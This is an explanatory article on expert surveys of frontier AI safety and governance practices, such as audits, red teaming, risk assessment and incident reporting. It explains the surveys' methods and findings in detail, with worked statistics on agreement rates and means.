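# Expert surveys on frontier AI safety and governance practices

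## What expert surveys of AI safety practices measure

In expert surveys of AI safety practices, researchers ask specialists what frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, should do to prevent harm. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In this literature, a practice is a policy, process or organisational structure inside such a company that is meant to reduce risk, such as hiring outside auditors or having a risk committee on the board. Researchers have run these surveys since 2023, mostly to inform lawmakers, standards bodies and the companies themselves.

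*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 51 experts, who rated their agreement with statements such as "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. An AGI lab is an organisation with the stated goal of building AGI, though the paper also counts Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. Respondents used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or answered "I don't know". The questionnaire had 50 statements, 20 of them optional, and the median respondent finished in 11 minutes. At roughly fifteen seconds a statement, the answers reflect quick professional reactions more than worked-out positions.

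### From answers to numbers

A graded set of answers like this is called a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert. To summarise the responses, researchers give each answer a number, from -2 for "strongly disagree" through 0 for "neither agree nor disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree".

Suppose that ten people answer the audit item. Five strongly agree, two somewhat agree, one neither agrees nor disagrees, one somewhat disagrees and one doesn't know. Seven of the ten agree to some degree, which gives an agreement rate of 70%. A researcher who leaves out the person who didn't know gets seven out of nine, or 78%. The mean agreement score uses only the nine people who placed themselves on the scale:

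(5 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × (−1)) / 9 = 11/9 ≈ 1.2

The result lies a little above "somewhat agree".

Schuett and colleagues include "I don't know" answers in their percentages but exclude them from their means. This makes little difference for most statements, because few respondents chose that answer, but it matters for the one on enterprise risk management, a company-wide framework for handling risk. For that statement, 13 of the 51 respondents answered "I don't know". The share who agreed was 57% of all 51 respondents, but 76% of the 38 who gave a rating.

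Two groups can also have the same mean but different agreement rates. If nine people all somewhat agree, the rate is 100% and the mean is 1. If six strongly agree and three somewhat disagree, the mean is still 1, but a third of the group disagrees. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers lie from their mean, is 0 in the first group and about 1.4 in the second. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) used it in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* to find the statements on which their respondents disagreed most. Using the mean also assumes that the step from "neither" to "somewhat agree" is as large as the step from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", which the answers themselves cannot confirm.

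### The practices that recur

Mostly the same few practices appear across this literature under slightly different names. Several of them happen before a model is released. In a pre-deployment risk assessment, the developer works out what could go wrong with a model, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, and uses the result to decide whether and how to release it. A dangerous capability evaluation is narrower. Testers measure whether the model can do particular harmful things, such as manipulate people or assist an attacker. In red teaming, people deliberately attack the model to find ways to make it misbehave. The 2023 statement specified red teams from outside the company.

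In a third-party audit, outsiders examine the model and judge its safety, or at least provide material for a judgement. In the survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) told respondents that the auditor could be a government or an independent body and would have real technical access, such as the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further).

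Security practices include protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so developers guard them against hackers, spies and their own staff. Staged deployment means releasing a model to a few users for a few applications, then widening access as confidence in its safety grows. Incident reporting means that the developer tells governments or other developers about accidents and near misses.

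Surveys draw the boundaries between these practices differently. Uuk and colleagues include dangerous capability evaluations in the pre-deployment risk assessment, whereas the 2023 questionnaire has a separate statement for each. They also have a single measure for information security, whereas the earlier questionnaire has several statements, including ones on espionage, security standards and tracking copies of the weights. The number of practices experts endorse therefore depends partly on how finely the researchers divide them.

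### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Experts who are asked "Should developers do this?" give a recommendation, which can take into account cost, fairness, feasibility and the example a company sets. An expert might well favour paying outsiders who report flaws in a model simply because it is cheap, while expecting little benefit from it.

Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to predict whether each of 27 measures would reduce four risks drawn from the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors such as power or digital infrastructure; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; and harmful discrimination. A measure might work well against one risk and poorly against another, which a general question about whether companies should adopt it would not show. Respondents could also mark a measure as not feasible. They were told to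 assume that the law required each measure, that the company carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Their ratings therefore apply to each measure under good conditions, and a company under commercial pressure may adopt a weaker version.

Asking whether a measure is a priority over others requires respondents to choose, whereas an agreement scale lets them endorse every measure. Uuk and colleagues therefore also had their experts pick the ten measures, out of 27, that would do the most in combination. Because each expert could pick only ten, the average measure can appear on at most 37% of the lists, even if the experts favor all of them.

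Some surveys measure experts' views on the size of AI risks rather than on safety practices. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had experts consider 24 kinds of AI risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and distribute 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), examined why experts' estimates of the danger differ so widely. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe.

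Experts can agree almost unanimously on a practice and still disagree widely about the risk it addresses. For example, one expert may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand and another at one in three, yet both may want an audit before release because an audit is a small burden compared with either risk. Experts who agree on the danger can also disagree about whether auditors would find anything.

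Individual studies also mix the questions. The survey on thresholds covered predefined levels, for instance of a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it, above which a developer must take further measures. Many of its 98 statements are recommendations, such as that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. Others are factual claims, such as that conflicts of interest can influence the people who set thresholds, and experts can agree with these without recommending anything. Saeri and colleagues came close to asking about effectiveness when they requested a second set of probabilities that assumed companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against the risks. However, they did not specify those efforts, and they acknowledge that their experts may have imagined different sets of policies. The difference between the two sets of probabilities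 reflects a judgement about mitigation in general, so nobody can attribute a specific part of it to audits or any other single practice.

### One-off surveys, Delphi studies and negotiated texts

In a one-off survey, each person answers once, without seeing the others' answers. The 2023 survey worked this way, collecting anonymous responses from 26 April to 8 May. Respondents were not fully separated, however, because 21 people from the invitation list attended an online workshop on the subject while the survey was still open. A one-off survey is quick and gives figures for every item, including the level of disagreement. But respondents who misread a statement have no chance to discover their mistake. If the questionnaire is purely numerical, the researchers also never learn the reasons for an answer, which Schuett and colleagues list as a limitation of their own study. Uuk and colleagues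 added space for written reasons and received about 120 pages of them.

A Delphi study adds further rounds. Saeri and colleagues collected ratings and reasons in September 2025. In October they showed the panel histograms of the ratings, the written reasons and summaries of those reasons, all anonymously, and let people revise their answers. They did the same in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Anonymity is meant to keep people from deferring to famous colleagues or to the majority. Sharing reasons is meant to clear up disagreements that arise only because people understood a definition differently, so any disagreement left after the last round should be substantive. A Delphi study also needs a rule for deciding when ratings count as consensus, ideally one that the researchers set in advance.

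A negotiated text, by contrast, is a document that people discuss and amend until they are willing to endorse it, often by signing. A recent example in AI safety is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The writers based their draft on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science backed by 29 governments, and on other work on research priorities. They sent it to a steering committee and to all participants in a May 2026 conference in Singapore. After several rounds of written and in-person comments, they published a text meant to contain "points of broad consensus". It lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who took part in their individual capacities.

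A consensus document such as the Singapore Consensus can show that people from rival companies and countries accept a common wording, which no questionnaire can do, but it does not provide an agreement rate. The list of contributors does not show how strongly each person agrees with any given sentence, and proposals that met resistance may have been dropped or softened. The Singapore Consensus also covers a different subject from the surveys. Its main report sets priorities for technical research and excludes policy research. Only a companion report covers practices, and only those for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. Citing the Singapore Consensus as further support for the practices in the 2023 list would therefore be a mistake.

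### Why researchers asked for opinions

When the first of these surveys went out, governments and standards bodies were already drafting rules, but there was almost no record of what the practices achieved. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI had only announced that it planned to commission third-party audits of frontier models, so nobody could compare results before and after such audits, as an aviation regulator can compare accident figures before and after a new requirement. Schuett and colleagues describe a simple path from practice to law: companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down and legislators adopt the standards. They noted that these steps often run in parallel, and they wanted to help best practices emerge. In *New Survey*, their summary for a wider public, they suggested that companies check their own conduct against the list of practices and that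 regulators use it to prioritize interventions.

The later studies addressed more specific needs. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and codes of practice for providers of general-purpose models were due by May 2025. Uuk and colleagues found many proposed frameworks for reducing risk but no systematic assessment of whether the measures in them worked. They knew of only one earlier study of expert consensus on safety practices, the 2023 survey. Saeri and colleagues likewise cite the scarcity of empirical data on many AI risks as a reason for using the Delphi method. Thresholds became pressing after the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where a ministerial statement and a set of voluntary company commitments both included them. The AI Act already contained one, which treats a model as posing systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Which other thresholds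 would be suitable and who should set them remained open questions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, helped run the expert survey on these questions and held a public consultation on risk thresholds.

The four main studies differ in size, and still more in what they asked.

| Study | Date | Sample | Items | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 practices survey, Schuett and colleagues | Conducted April–May 2023 | 51 experts from AI companies, academia, civil society and other sectors | 50 statements | Should developers do this? |
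| 2024 mitigations survey, Uuk and colleagues | Published November 2024 | 76 experts on AI safety and on four fields of risk | 27 measures, each against four risks | Would this measure effectively reduce the risk? Which ten would do most together? |
| Thresholds survey, Schuett and colleagues | Conducted September–October 2024, published August 2025 | 166 experts, invited from the OECD's AI network and from outside it | 98 statements under 13 headings | What should thresholds look like, who should set them, and what should follow when a system exceeds one? |
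| 2026 risk Delphi, Saeri and colleagues | Conducted September–November 2025, published June 2026 | 272 experts from 37 countries | 24 risks, with and without added mitigation | How probable is each level of harm within five years, who is vulnerable, and who is responsible? |

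## Agreement with a practice: the 2023 survey of fifty statements

The 2023 survey has the simplest design of the four studies and records the opinions of 51 people at a single point in time. It opened on 26 April 2023, six weeks after GPT-4's release, while European legislators were still debating what the AI Act should require of general-purpose models.

Schuett and colleagues took their statements from four sources. Some statements described what individual companies already did, such as assessing risks before deployment. Others described company plans, such as outside audits. That idea came from OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which the company thought it important "that efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems" and promised details later in the year. Further proposals came from the research literature, including incident reporting and audits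 of a company's governance structure. The remaining statements came from conversations with experts and colleagues.

Each of the 20 optional statements was rated by 36 to 39 people, so roughly a quarter of the sample is missing from those results. (The published list marks only 19 statements as optional. The twentieth must be the one on chief risk officers, because only 38 people answered it.) Most of the least popular practices were optional, so the bottom of the ranking is less certain than the top.

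The researchers pre-registered the study, which means they publicly committed to an analysis plan in advance. This makes it harder to hunt for a striking result afterwards. They departed from the plan in a few places, dropping the regressions on sector and gender because the sample was too small and adding some summary figures, including the number of statements that won a majority. That number became one of the headline results, but it is a simple count that anyone can check against the published answers.

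As planned, the researchers also used k-means clustering to look for groups of respondents with similar answers. They tried two to ten groups and settled on four, but the four were poorly separated. They therefore found no sign of opposing factions, such as one that trusts internal controls and another that wants outside oversight. With so few respondents, they could easily have missed such factions.

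The workshop for invited experts took place on 5 May, three days before the survey closed. It covered how to create and implement best practices, and the researchers reminded attendees to fill in the questionnaire. Some respondents may therefore have answered after discussing the survey's subject for an hour. The published results combine early and late answers, so the size of any effect on the responses is unknown.

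### The overall result

Respondents gave 2,285 ratings, including "I don't know" answers. They agreed in 1,961 of these, including 1,284 in which they strongly agreed. They disagreed in only 103 (4.5%), were neutral in 123, and answered "I don't know" in 98. The mean agreement score across the 50 statements was 1.39, a little under halfway from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree".

The agreement rate averaged 85.2% across the fifty statements, with each statement weighted equally regardless of how many people answered it. According to the published counts, respondents expressed agreement in 88.6% of ratings on the 30 required statements and 80.3% of ratings on the 20 optional ones.

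The paper reports two figures of 98% that are easy to confuse. A majority of respondents agreed with 98% of the statements (49 of 50), and 98% of respondents (50 of 51) agreed with each of the most popular statements. The first figure would be the same even if only 51% of respondents had agreed with each of those 49 statements.

### Fifty out of fifty-one

The abstract of the paper names five practices that 98% of respondents endorsed, but the results section lists seven. The abstract omits monitoring deployed systems and reviewing research internally before publication. These two had the same agreement rate as the others but slightly lower means, because fewer people agreed strongly. For each practice, the remaining 2% was a single respondent, and the reasons for not agreeing varied by practice.

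| Practice | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | The remaining respondent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 47 | 3 | Neither agreed nor disagreed | 1.90 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 44 | 6 | Didn't know | 1.88 |
| Third-party model audits | 43 | 7 | Somewhat disagreed | 1.80 |
| Safety restrictions on use | 42 | 8 | Neither agreed nor disagreed | 1.80 |
| External red teaming | 42 | 8 | Strongly disagreed | 1.76 |
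| Monitoring systems and their uses | 40 | 10 | Somewhat disagreed | 1.75 |
| Internal review before publication | 38 | 12 | Strongly disagreed | 1.69 |

The means follow directly from the counts. For pre-deployment risk assessment:

(47 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 51 = 97/51 ≈ 1.90

For third-party model audits:

(43 × 2 + 7 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 51 = 92/51 ≈ 1.80

The gap between risk assessments and audits totals five points across 51 respondents. Four more people chose "somewhat agree" rather than "strongly agree" for audits than for risk assessments, and the one person who didn't agree was slightly against audits but neutral on risk assessments. This gap is too small to show that experts in 2023 valued risk assessments more than audits. Both scores are also close to 2, the top of the scale, so a respondent who considered one practice indispensable and another very good could not show the difference.

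Whether a practice reaches 98% agreement depends partly on how many people answered. Three optional statements (having a plan for security incidents, repeating capability evaluations after deployment, and protecting against espionage) each had just one respondent who did not agree, but their rates are about 97% because only 37 to 39 people answered them, rather than 51. Including these three, ten practices were one respondent short of unanimous agreement, and none reached it.

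A different list of seven statements drew no disagreement. One was about know-your-customer screening, which means checking who customers are before they can use a powerful model. Of the 38 people who rated it, 33 agreed, four were neutral and one didn't know. Another was that a "significant fraction" of a company's staff should work on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) rather than on making models more capable. Of the 51 people who rated it, 49 agreed and two were neutral, though each was free to decide what fraction is significant.

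### Security

Several statements concerned protection against theft, sabotage and misuse of access. Overall agreement with these statements was high, and the differences in agreement among them are more informative than the differences among the highest-rated statements in the full survey.

Having a plan for responding to incidents such as cyberattacks scored 1.74, with 38 of 39 people in favour. Taking "adequate measures" against industrial and state-sponsored espionage scored 1.63. Both statements let a company choose the measures, and it could comply with the first just by writing a document.

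The statement on security standards named two, ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, but added that such standards would need tailoring to AGI labs. Its mean was still high at 1.48. However, seven of 51 respondents answered "I don't know" and three strongly disagreed, the largest number to do so for any statement in the survey. Schuett and colleagues think the examples may have been too specific, which would explain the "I don't know" answers but doesn't obviously explain the strong disagreement. Those who disagreed might have thought the named standards too weak, too bureaucratic or the wrong ones, but the questionnaire did not collect reasons.

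Dual control requires at least two people to approve critical decisions, such as changes to the training data or the release of a model. This guards against error and against rogue or compromised employees. Of 38 respondents, 32 agreed and one disagreed, for a mean of 1.43. Sharing information about threats and incidents with other developers scored 1.49, and no one disagreed. A system for tracking all copies of a powerful model's weights scored slightly lower, at 1.31, mostly because five respondents were neutral and three didn't know.

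The most demanding security statement was that protection should grow with the capabilities of the models, eventually matching or exceeding that of intelligence agencies. The paper labels this "military-grade information security", and the statement gives defence against nation states as an example. Of 51 people, 30 strongly agreed and 15 somewhat agreed, giving a mean of 1.40. Because the statement includes the word "eventually", these answers don't show that respondents wanted such protection in 2023 or thought any company could achieve it.

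### Release decisions and risk governance

Nearly everyone wanted "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models, but support was weaker for statements describing a particular way of releasing them. For staged deployment, 92% of respondents agreed, but 22 of those 47 people agreed only somewhat, and the mean score was 1.33. Offering powerful models only through an API, so that customers send requests to the company's servers and never hold the weights, had a mean score of 1.19. Under that statement, developers should only "strongly consider" the approach, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that firmer wording would have scored lower still. They also suggest that respondents held back because the right release strategy depends on the circumstances.

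The statement on open-sourcing was one of the few that clearly divided respondents. It said that developers should not open-source powerful models, which would let anyone download and run them, unless they can demonstrate that doing so is sufficiently safe. Twenty-nine people strongly agreed, 14 somewhat agreed, and seven disagreed. The statement on avoiding hype around AGI had a similar agreement rate (86%, compared with 84% for open-sourcing) and mean score (1.18, compared with 1.25), but only one person disagreed with it, and most of its supporters agreed only somewhat.

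Of 51 respondents, 47 agreed that a company should pause development if it detects "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", including 38 who agreed strongly.

Three statements dealt with who inside a company is responsible for risk. Mean agreement was 1.39 for a permanent risk committee on the board of directors, 1.38 for a chief risk officer, and 1.29 for an internal audit team that reports to the board and is independent of senior management. The researchers found no public information showing that the AGI labs had any of these structures, and they concluded that the companies needed to improve their risk governance. One of two reviewers who assessed the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, found it "difficult to see how this conclusion can be reached from the paper's results" (quoted in the post *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI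 safety"*). The reviewer has a point, because the survey shows that most respondents favoured these structures, but the claim that companies lacked them rests on the researchers' own search of public sources. Neither the survey nor the search addresses whether adding them would make a company safer.

### The bottom of the list

No statement had a negative mean, but a few were much closer to zero than the rest. The table gives the seven lowest means, with agreement rates calculated with and without the people who answered "I don't know".

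| Practice | Answered | Agreed | Didn't know | Rate, all answers | Rate, without "I don't know" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify other labs before deployment | 38 | 16 | 6 | 42% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Avoid capability jumps | 37 | 21 | 4 | 57% | 64% | 0.64 |
| Let other labs scrutinise models before deployment | 39 | 23 | 7 | 59% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Notify negatively affected parties | 36 | 20 | 8 | 56% | 71% | 0.89 |
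| Notify a state actor before deployment | 51 | 37 | 3 | 73% | 77% | 0.90 |
| Treat internal deployments like external ones | 36 | 28 | 1 | 78% | 80% | 0.97 |
| Enterprise risk management | 51 | 29 | 13 | 57% | 76% | 1.00 |

The only practice without majority support was telling other labs before deploying a powerful model. It fell short mainly because 11 people were neutral (the highest neutral share of any statement) and six didn't know; five disagreed.

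Respondents were willing to have companies tell each other what had gone wrong. The statement that developers should report accidents and near misses to governments and other labs scored 1.72, and sharing information about security threats also scored well. Respondents were much less sure about companies telling each other their plans or giving a competitor's researchers access to an unreleased model. They were also less sure about sharing plans with governments, where notifying a state actor of an upcoming deployment scored 0.90 and registering large training runs with one scored 1.06.

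Commercial secrecy and competition law are both possible explanations. People at the May workshop named antitrust concerns as an obstacle to practices that involve cooperation between companies, along with the pressure to race and the fear of giving up profit for safety while rivals do not. Schuett and colleagues add that respondents may have thought advance notice infeasible. They suggest it may be more feasible than people assume, because OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day, though they concede that this could be a coincidence. The shared date is weak evidence in any case, since a company can match a rival's release date without advance notice from the rival.

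Avoiding capability jumps drew the highest share of disagreement in the survey, at 16%. The statement was that developers "should not deploy models that are much more capable than any existing models". Taken literally, this would require a company with a large technical lead to hold back its best model, or release weaker versions first, however well it had tested the model. Some respondents may have rejected that consequence while accepting the idea behind it. A related statement, that companies should increase the computing power of their largest training runs only gradually, scored higher, at 1.16.

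The statement on internal deployments was that companies should treat their own use of a model, for instance to write code, much as they treat a release to customers, and in particular should assess the risks first. Although it ranked low, 28 of the 36 people who answered agreed with it and three disagreed. Only ten agreed strongly, whereas 47 of 51 strongly agreed with the general statement on pre-deployment risk assessment. Many respondents evidently felt less urgency about a model that stays inside the company, or were thinking of a public release when they rated the general statement.

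The exact order within this group means little. Five of the seven statements were optional, and the standard errors for the three lowest means are between 0.17 and 0.20, at least as large as the gaps between neighbouring scores. The gap between the whole group and the top of the list is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

### When many people don't know

Enterprise risk management had the highest share of "I don't know" answers, at 25.5% (13 people), and its rank depends on whether such answers are counted. Across all answers, 57% agreed with it and 59% agreed with scrutiny by other labs. Among those who gave a rating, the shares were 76% and 72%.

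Both calculations are correct. The rate over all answers measures how many of the experts were willing to support the practice, which matters to anyone claiming their support. The rate without "I don't know" measures how opinion divided among those who had one, but it doesn't show how the other 13 would have answered after an explanation. The rate over all answers would have risen to 82% (42 of 51 people) if all 13 had then agreed, and stayed at 57% if none had.

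Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents did not know what enterprise risk management was. The statement gave two examples, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 31000, but these probably helped only people who already knew them. The researchers say they should have described the concept more accessibly. If their suspicion is right, the low rate reflects unfamiliarity with a term from corporate management more than doubt about the practice. Unfamiliar terms are a less likely explanation for the "I don't know" answers on notifying affected parties and on scrutiny by other labs, because both statements use everyday language. Respondents may have been unsure who would count as affected, or whether scrutiny by other labs could work.

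### Fifty practices the list left out

At the end of the questionnaire, respondents could name important practices that were missing, and they proposed 50. The researchers rephrased the proposals to protect respondents' anonymity. Slightly fewer than 50 are distinct new practices, since two are nearly identical calls for "realistic catastrophic risk models" and others elaborate on statements already in the survey.

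Some proposals covered subjects that the original list barely touched. Respondents wanted companies to protect whistleblowers, to let citizen assemblies help decide what level of risk is acceptable, and to disclose the environmental costs of their systems and the labour practices behind their training data. One suggested limiting harm to AI systems themselves, in case they turn out to be sentient. Another wanted companies to track how far their models could automate AI research. Respondents also called for caps on model size and for "red lines" set in advance.

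Several respondents raised the tension between profit and public benefit. They proposed a governance structure that allows a company to give up profit for the sake of society, and measures to avoid being sued for doing so. Two people independently suggested a merge-and-assist clause, a promise to stop competing with another responsible developer that is close to building AGI and to help it instead. Two also suggested some kind of internal review board. Each of the other practices came from only one person.

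Schuett and colleagues take the proposals as a sign that their 50 practices are not enough for good governance. That seems fair, but the survey did not measure agreement with the new proposals. Respondents might have disagreed more about a cap on model size than about anything on the original list. The high average agreement applies to the statements the researchers chose, and it could have been lower if the list had included more proposals to change a company's business or legal structure.

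### "A feature, not a bug"

The researchers suspect that the abstract wording of the statements raised agreement. Respondents judged the idea of an audit, for example, without being told who would carry it out, when, or what would happen if a model failed. The researchers kept the wording general on purpose and call the resulting agreement "a feature, not a bug". They think a survey can first identify ideas with broad support, and others can then work out the details. They ask readers to take the answers as views on the overall idea of each practice, with the "why", "how" and "when" still open. Some respondents may have had immediate adoption in mind, and others adoption in three to five years or as AGI approached.

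Both of The Unjournal's reviewers rated the paper highly (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). But one wrote that the statements mostly capture "agreement in principle" and wondered whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits if these significantly delayed product releases. The survey results cannot show this, because no statement paired a practice with a downside.

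The other reviewer questioned where the statements came from. If researchers draw practices from what companies already do or plan to do, and then ask people at those companies whether they approve, agreement is unsurprising. The top of the list fits this concern. According to the paper, red teaming was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023, and all three were working on dangerous capability evaluations. But this can't fully explain the agreement. The researchers found no public information on whether the companies had emergency response plans or how far they reported safety incidents, yet both practices scored above 1.6. About four in five respondents also supported board risk committees and chief risk officers, which the companies did not appear to have.

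The survey's general wording is defensible as a way to decide what to work on next. A practice that experts reject even in the abstract would hardly be worth specifying, and they rejected few of the practices in the survey. The general wording is less useful to a regulator who has to write a rule. Workshop participants named as one obstacle to best practices the lack of suitable criteria for model audits and dangerous capability evaluations, each of which 50 of 51 respondents had endorsed.

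## Judged effectiveness and choice among measures

An expert can recommend a practice while doubting that it will do much good. An expert may also think that cutting models off from the web would make cyberattacks harder, but oppose doing so because the models would become much less useful. Uuk and colleagues caution that experts who thought a measure could reduce a risk did not necessarily support its adoption.

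In 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts only whether they recommended various practices, and agreement averaged 85% across the statements. A year later, Uuk and colleagues asked experts to predict whether measures would effectively reduce particular risks, and agreement averaged 61% across all measures and risks. For example, 92% of the 2023 respondents recommended staged deployment, while between 51% and 62% of the 2024 respondents, depending on the risk, expected it to work. Different people answered differently worded questions, so the size of the gap means little, but experts were clearly more willing to recommend practices than to predict that they would work.

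### From 37 measures to 27

The researchers developed the 2024 survey from a literature review and a trial run, which took place in June 2024 at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Fifteen workshop participants rated 37 measures by how far each would reduce systemic risks over the next five years. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Participants gave their highest ratings to red lines for intolerable risk, a larger share of staff working on safety, pre-deployment risk assessments, third-party audits and whistleblower protections. Labels for AI-generated content came last, just below restrictions on deepfakes, dual control, automatic limits on users with a record of misuse, and ethics reviews. No measure got the top rating, "extremely effective", from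 a majority, and the researchers concluded that developers would need a combination of measures.

They then revised the list, dropping some measures, adding others and merging several. For example, dual control and ethics boards became part of "risk-focused governance structures", along with board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams. Respondents to the main survey rated that package well, but this doesn't show what they thought of dual control or ethics boards, which workshop participants had put near the bottom.

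The main survey ran in August 2024. Of the 303 people invited, 76 responded, only six of them from industry. Each respondent rated the 27 measures against each of the four risks, giving 108 ratings in all. They also gave written reasons and made a final choice of ten measures. The published charts combine all 76 respondents' ratings for every risk. Only 12 respondents specialised in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, so the ratings for those risks come mostly from non-specialists.

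The table shows the percentage of all 76 respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed that a measure would effectively reduce each risk. The denominator includes people who answered "I don't know" or "not feasible". The last column shows the percentage who chose the measure as one of their ten.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN dangers | Discrimination | Among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
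| Third-party audits before deployment | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 | 64 |
| Incident reporting and security information sharing | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 | 55 |
| Whistleblower protections | 72 | 66 | 75 | 70 | 54 |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 | 53 |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 74 | 59 | 79 | 63 | 49 |
| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | 61 | 46 | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| Intolerable-risk thresholds | 72 | 51 | 78 | 54 | 45 |
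| External assessment of testing procedures | 79 | 63 | 83 | 74 | 45 |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 68 | 51 | 84 | 66 | 42 |
| Advanced information security | 63 | 49 | 66 | 36 | 41 |
| Staged deployment | 59 | 51 | 62 | 58 | 41 |
| Investment in safety relative to capabilities | 71 | 62 | 79 | 70 | 41 |
| Capability restrictions | 72 | 49 | 75 | 33 | 41 |
| Advanced model access for outside researchers | 75 | 66 | 82 | 80 | 39 |
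| Basic access and legal protection for vetted researchers | 71 | 68 | 72 | 76 | 36 |
| Pre-development risk assessments | 61 | 55 | 66 | 53 | 34 |
| Robustness to adversarial attacks | 64 | 45 | 68 | 54 | 33 |
| Curation of training data | 51 | 41 | 71 | 66 | 33 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws (bug bounties) | 57 | 41 | 64 | 58 | 32 |
| Transparent governance structures | 67 | 61 | 67 | 61 | 32 |
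| Sharing safety cases (arguments that a model is safe) | 67 | 50 | 67 | 62 | 30 |
| Know-your-customer screening | 62 | 53 | 70 | 39 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning restrictions | 46 | 51 | 61 | 53 | 24 |
| Registration of large training runs | 42 | 32 | 46 | 34 | 18 |
| Training models to be harmless | 37 | 37 | 46 | 51 | 17 |
| Safety drills | 64 | 43 | 63 | 34 | 16 |
| Removing harmful capabilities (unlearning) | 37 | 16 | 50 | 26 | 9 |

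Uuk and colleagues single out three measures: incident reporting (70–91% agreement across the four risks), pre-deployment risk assessment (70–86%), and third-party audits (62–87%). They describe these as having more than 60% agreement for every risk and appearing on more than 40% of the lists of ten. Whistleblower protections (66–75%), external assessment of testing procedures, and investment in safety also meet both conditions. The first three have the highest average ratings, but the results don't clearly separate them from the other measures.

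A high percentage of agreement also doesn't show that respondents expected a large effect. They rated how far they agreed that a measure would "effectively reduce" a risk, so someone who strongly agreed may have been certain of a modest reduction or may have expected a large one. Workshop participants had rated degrees of effectiveness, but the main survey replaced that scale with one of agreement, which can also encourage people to agree with a statement whatever it says.

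### How ratings changed with the risk

Ratings of capability restrictions varied most across risks. These restrictions limit what a deployed model can do, for instance by preventing it from browsing the web or setting its own sub-goals. Three quarters of respondents expected them to reduce CBRN risks, but only a third expected them to reduce discrimination. That makes sense, because a model that cannot browse or act alone is less useful to an attacker but can still give biased advice about job applicants.

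Filtering, which blocks dangerous requests and answers such as viral genome sequences, had 84% agreement for CBRN risks and 51% for risks to democratic processes. Intolerable-risk thresholds, which are red lines set by a third party at which a company must immediately halt development or deployment, had 78% and 51% agreement for the same two risks. Perhaps respondents found it easier to imagine such a line for help with a nerve agent than for the erosion of public debate.

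Over 60% of experts agreed that safety drills would work against CBRN dangers and disruption of critical sectors, but 34% agreed for discrimination. In their comments, experts explained that companies can rehearse for sudden emergencies but would struggle to simulate a harm that builds up slowly. Experts rated data curation, which means filtering harmful or poor material out of the training data, highly against CBRN dangers and discrimination but poorly against the other two risks. For discrimination, 36 respondents strongly agreed that it would work, more than for any other measure.

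The judged effectiveness of whistleblower protections varied by only nine points. An employee can report a neglected biosecurity test as easily as a biased product, so the measure's effectiveness depends less on how the harm would occur.

Averaged over the 27 measures, agreement was 70% for CBRN dangers, 65% for critical sectors, 57% for discrimination and 52% for democratic processes. Respondents may have considered democratic harms harder for a developer to prevent. The selection of measures could also explain the lower figure for democratic processes, since many deal with misuse and accidents and few would affect how people use political content.

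Advanced information security protects model weights from thieves and disloyal staff. Agreement that it is effective ranged from 36% to 66% across the risks, but 16 to 19 of the 76 respondents answered "I don't know", depending on the risk. Without them, agreement rises to 83% for CBRN dangers, 80% for critical sectors, 65% for democratic processes and 47% for discrimination. For critical sectors, the same calculation gives third-party audits about 84%, which narrows their lead over security from 16 points to about four. Most of the apparent doubt about security came from people who felt unable to judge it. The low rating for discrimination has another explanation, since protecting a model's weights does not make the model less biased.

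### What "not feasible" meant

Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of experts considered each measure technically feasible. They inferred this from a question that let respondents mark a measure "not feasible" instead of rating it, if they believed the science or technology was too immature for a company to implement it robustly. The researchers counted every other answer, including "I don't know", as a judgment that the measure was feasible.

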